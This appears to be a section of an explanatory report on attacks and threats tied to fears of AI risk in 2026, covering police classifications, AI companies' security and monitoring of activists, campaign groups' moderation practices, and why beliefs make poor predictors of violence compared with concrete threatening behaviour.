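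People are more likely to blame a movement's ideas wrongly if they look for an explanation only after an attack. Imagine ten unrelated movements of the same size, none of which makes its members more violent. If each has about a 9.5% chance of containing an attacker in a given year, the chance that at least one of them will is about 63%. Journalists will then investigate that movement and find alarming statements in its forums, but they won't check the other nine, where similar statements might be just as common.

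To measure the effect of the AI-risk argument on violence, researchers would need to compare people who had encountered it with similar people who had not. For the Altman case, useful comparisons would include other distressed young people in the same chat server, and people with the same illness who had never heard of AI risk. Nobody seems to have published such a study, which would have to be very large because attacks are so rare.

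The AI-risk argument might not increase the total number of violent people but still direct some of them towards AI companies instead of, for example, politicians. A comparison could then find more danger to AI researchers but no more violence in society overall. Kaczynski may be a similar case, because his wish to kill seems to have come before his argument against technology.

Joy warned about self-replicating machines in 2000, and Yudkowsky has been writing about AI risk for more than two decades, yet the first serious alleged attack by someone afraid of extinction did not come until 2026. That gap is some evidence that such warnings seldom lead to violence. But their audience grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Thompson's killing, the disputes over data centres and rapid advances in AI all followed within a few years. One attack is too little evidence to separate the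 effects of the larger audience from those of the other events.

Most of what is known about motives comes from the attackers, who have reasons to mislead. ITS claimed murders it probably did not commit, and Kaczynski gave a more personal account of his motives in his journal than in his essay. The full text of the document Moreno-Gama carried is not public.

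## How police, companies and campaign groups have responded

Nobody knows how much public warnings about AI contribute to violence, but police and companies have had to respond to it. In 2026 prosecutors charged suspects, and AI companies paid for guards and advertised for threat analysts. Police and companies also collected information about people who object to AI, most of whom have broken no law.

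### What American agencies have and haven't classified

WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centres, the 80 offices through which federal, state and local police share intelligence. Some news coverage of these documents gave the impression that the US government had formally recognised a new kind of extremist. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*, for example, said federal agencies were warning of a "new domestic threat category".

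In May 2026, WIRED traced the term "anti-tech violent extremism" to the New York police's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau (*US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows*). WIRED and Gizmodo both noted that the term appears in no public FBI or DHS report on domestic extremism.

A new federal category would not create a new crime. The FBI has long had a category for attackers who fit none of its others, so agents could already investigate someone who tried to kill an AI researcher. The new category would be more likely to change how officers see people who have not attacked anyone.

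Analysts in the New York report predicted that disruption from AI over the next five years might lead to extremist activity and large protests that "devolve into civil unrest". They also worried that "paranoid views regarding AI" would spread after the trial of the Zizians. Their example was the belief that a godlike AI is coming and that people must devote themselves to making it comply with human morality. WIRED notes that milder versions of this fear are common among AI researchers. The description also fits many alignment researchers, whose job is more or less to make AI comply with human morality and whom the police are supposed to protect.

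Fusion centres have circulated warnings about data centres too. One in western Pennsylvania thought that foreign states, criminals and environmental extremists might target them. According to AI Directory's summary of WIRED's findings, one report listed photography and observing security as signs of suspicious activity, and the documents also describe monitoring of local budget and school board meetings where residents had criticised data centres. Someone planning arson might well photograph the site first, but so might journalists and neighbours preparing objections, who far outnumber arsonists.

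Computing reports that the FBI told WIRED it investigates people who commit violence or intend to. That rule is sensible, but it does not seem to justify watching a school board meeting. Fusion centres, which state and local agencies run, may be applying a looser rule.

The FBI has emphasised protecting the industry in its public statements. When the Department of Justice announced the charges against Moreno-Gama, the bureau promised not to tolerate threats against "our nation's innovation leaders". This was a statement of priorities and gave agents no new powers.

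#### Political pressure on critics

WIRED connects the reports with National Security Presidential Memorandum 7. It says President Trump used the memorandum to tell the Justice Department to target people with "anti-American", "anti-Christian" and "anti-capitalism" beliefs. Opposition to technology is not one of these, but an official could easily regard a protest against a technology company as anti-capitalist.

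In September 2026 the Justice Department warned that anyone who furthers the goals of a foreign power in public, even at a demonstration, must notify the government or risk prosecution. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, reads this as a threat to opponents of AI, because Trump had begun posting two days earlier that opposition to AI was a treasonous conspiracy that began in China. The timing makes his reading plausible, but the warning does not identify any protests. American law on foreign agents also generally applies to people who act at a foreign government's request or direction, so a resident who opposes a data centre for her own reasons does not become an agent just because China welcomes her opposition.

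Another proposal would have the government designate AI as critical infrastructure, like dams, nuclear facilities and hospitals. Boguslaw (2026) reports in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that this would allow AI companies and federal agencies to share more information about US citizens. His sources expect the main result to be more surveillance of individual critics. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for the designation, arguing that almost every other kind of critical infrastructure now uses AI.

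That is a good reason to protect data centres against arson and hacking. But backup systems could provide much of the protection without requiring information about anyone's opinions. Lubrano similarly recommends designing infrastructure without a single point of failure, so that one burnt cable cannot disable a whole network.

#### Europol

Europol counts attacks under broad ideological categories such as "left-wing and anarchist", which would not fit an attacker who feared human extinction. But broad categories give police less reason to treat dislike of technology alone as a warning sign.

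### Guards for executives and staff

Anthropic spent $2.75 million on security for Dario Amodei in 2025, more than four times his salary (Lin, 2026, *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*). The figure comes from documents the company filed before it sold shares to the public. The spending came before the attack on Altman's home, which suggests the industry was already worried about violence.

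Lin also reports that threats against AI executives rose sevenfold in 2026. This is alarming, but the original number may have been small, and a company that hires people to look for threats will find more of them.

Ellis and colleagues found that executives at large and small technology companies were reconsidering their security and how they talk about their products. Using calmer language costs nothing, unlike hiring guards, which is expensive. But executives who believe that AI is dangerous would leave the public worse informed if they said so less often.

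Most employees and guards have much less protection than a chief executive. In late summer 2026, the guards who patrol the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic authorised a strike over pay, and Anthropic suggested that its staff work from home. Boguslaw quotes a union leader who asked who could survive in San Francisco on $22 an hour. At that wage, what Anthropic spent on protecting Amodei would pay about 60 full-time guards for a year. The company may still have spent the money well, since a Claude user had reportedly threatened Amodei by name. But if Veilleux-Lepage is right that attackers will turn to easier targets as executives become harder to reach, companies will need to spend more on protecting everyone else.

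Universities have a harder choice, because the identity checks and escorts that Mexican campuses introduced after the 2011 letter bombs also hinder students and colleagues.

### Anthropic's monitoring of activists

In September 2026, journalists including Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, reported that Anthropic was watching its opponents. Boguslaw did the original investigation, using job advertisements and a podcast interview with two of the company's security managers.

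One advertisement offered $180,000 to $230,000 for an intelligence specialist to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" global threats. Its examples included terrorism, crime and activism. In the podcast, a manager named Keon Ellison described an executive's trip to a city where activists had planned a protest. The organisers moved it forward, and Samdesk, a company that Anthropic pays to detect risks, warned the security team about an hour in advance. The team took the executive by another route to a service entrance at the hotel.

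Another of the company's security managers said the aim was to move from reacting to incidents to "proactive and predictive" work. Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach, a term from science fiction that suggests punishing people for things they have not done. None of the Anthropic staff he quotes used the term.

Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. In July it had told *The Wall Street Journal* that it tracks "concerning behavior over time" to notice early when someone is becoming more dangerous. The *Journal* reported that the company was already tracking several people involved in incidents it took to the police.

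In 2025 Anthropic also advertised for a specialist to search social media and the dark web for threats relevant to the people it protects. In a later advertisement, it asked for experience in behavioural threat assessment, which means using people's behaviour to judge how dangerous they are.

Critics were not reassured. Common Dreams quotes the technology journalist Brian Merchant, who joked that "you know what you're doing is good" when you need a surveillance system to find the best exit for avoiding the public. Boguslaw thinks the monitoring conflicts with Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance. He also fears that if AI becomes critical infrastructure, officials will label ordinary opponents extremists.

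The hotel story is the weakest part of the case against the company, because learning the time of a public protest so that an executive can leave by another door hurts nobody. The advertisement is more troubling, because it lists activism beside terrorism without distinguishing a march from a firebombing, and analysts may have to decide whom to record. Anthropic does not seem to have published how many people it tracks, what someone must do to be included, or when it deletes a name. Publishing this information would answer much of the criticism without helping an attacker.

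### What campaign groups can control

Campaign groups can decide who speaks for them, who handles their money and what their members carry at a protest. PauseAI US makes its volunteers promise to remain nonviolent, and Stop AI kept Kirchner away from its funds. These measures make it harder for anyone to use a group to organise or pay for violence.

The groups cannot control who reads their arguments. Anyone could join PauseAI's public chat server, and Moreno-Gama had no role there that the organisation could have revoked. When he allegedly raised the subject of violence on Stop AI's forum, the group's ban on discussing it kept the subject off the forum but also ended the group's chance of finding out why he had asked. A moderator who wrote to him privately might have learned something alarming or only had a long argument about ethics, and few volunteers have any training for that conversation.

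Forum moderators could hide a violent message from other users, keep a copy, and ask someone with experience of threats to look at it. Groups need to make this rule in advance, because moderators may otherwise delete messages that investigators need, as a PauseAI moderator began to do.

Groups can also warn a possible target, as Stop AI did when Kirchner disappeared. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, but that afternoon a member of OpenAI's communications team told staff that Kirchner had "expressed interest in causing physical harm" to them, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist*. OpenAI may have had other information. Even so, people who give such warnings should separate what they have seen or heard from what they fear might happen.

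### Why a belief is a poor warning sign

Suppose a million people believe that AI may cause human extinction, and ten of them are dangerous. Suppose also that the police build an extraordinarily accurate tool for predicting violence, perhaps a program that reads people's posts. It catches 99% of the dangerous people and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
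| Flagged | 9.9 | 9,999.9 | about 10,010 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | 989,990.1 | about 989,990 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one in every thousand people on the list is dangerous. Harmless people outnumber dangerous ones by about 100,000 to one, so even with a 1% error rate, the screen flags far more harmless people than dangerous ones. One investigator would need about 45 years to check the whole list at one working day per name. For even half the people on the list to be dangerous, the screen could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 100,000.

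A second screen, just as accurate, would cut the list to about 110 people, ten of them dangerous. But this works only if the two screens make unrelated mistakes. Two programs that read posts about AI would probably flag many of the same angry, harmless people.

There may also be fewer than ten dangerous people in a million. If there were only one, the screen would still flag about 10,000 harmless people.

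### Judging people by what they do

Threat assessment usually begins with a report about a particular person, perhaps from a frightened colleague. The assessor asks whether the person has said he intends to hurt someone, found out where the target lives or works, obtained a weapon, or travelled towards the target. The assessor also looks for anything that might hold him back, such as a family trying to get him treatment.

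These signs are much rarer than a belief about AI. Suppose six of the ten dangerous people tell someone that they want to kill a named executive and also look up where the executive lives. Suppose one in 20,000 of the harmless people does the same, perhaps as a tasteless joke. The police would then have 56 people to consider, about one in nine of them dangerous. These figures are invented, and the method would miss four of the ten dangerous people, but a police force can look carefully at 56 people and could not do that with 10,000.

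If the allegations against Moreno-Gama are true, he gave several such signs before the attack, but different people saw them. Podcast hosts heard him talk about "Luigi-ing" executives, users of Stop AI's forum saw his question about violence, and his parents knew that he was ill. He allegedly also drew up a list of names and addresses and travelled from Texas to San Francisco, perhaps without telling anyone why. The forum question alone would have been weak grounds for calling the police, but someone who knew all of this would have had very strong ones.

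This is the best argument for sharing information. Lubrano wants companies, universities and government agencies to share intelligence about threats to people who represent technology, and Anthropic's practice of tracking behaviour over time has a similar purpose. But the benefit depends on what they share. If they include everyone who has criticised an AI company, they will again be screening people for their beliefs.

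Waiting until a threat is certain can be disastrous. Mother Jones (2026) describes how OpenAI's staff debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user. The company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of "credible and imminent" risk, and banned the account instead. Eight months later, in February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five children at a secondary school. The shooting had nothing to do with AI researchers, but a company that reads a threat against its own staff must also decide whether to tell the police.

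The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. A company that reported every similar conversation would also report novelists and people who were only venting, as the man in South Korea apparently was. The local police already knew about other worrying behaviour by the killer, so one more report might have changed nothing. Still, a reporting threshold of imminent harm seems too high, because once an attack is imminent it may be too late for anything gentler than an arrest. A lower threshold would be easier to defend if a report usually led to a conversation or an offer of treatment.

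Lubrano warns that the authorities should not mistake groups calling for regulation or transparency for extremists. He argues that people harmed by technology deserve a say in it, and that repressing their concerns might push some of them towards violence, though he does not measure that effect. His warning applies to all these measures, but still allows the police and companies to intervene early, as long as they act because of what someone has done.

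His advice also makes practical sense, because other activists are the most likely to notice when an activist is becoming dangerous. Stop AI's members went to the police about their own co-founder, and they might have hesitated if they had expected the police to treat them as suspects too.
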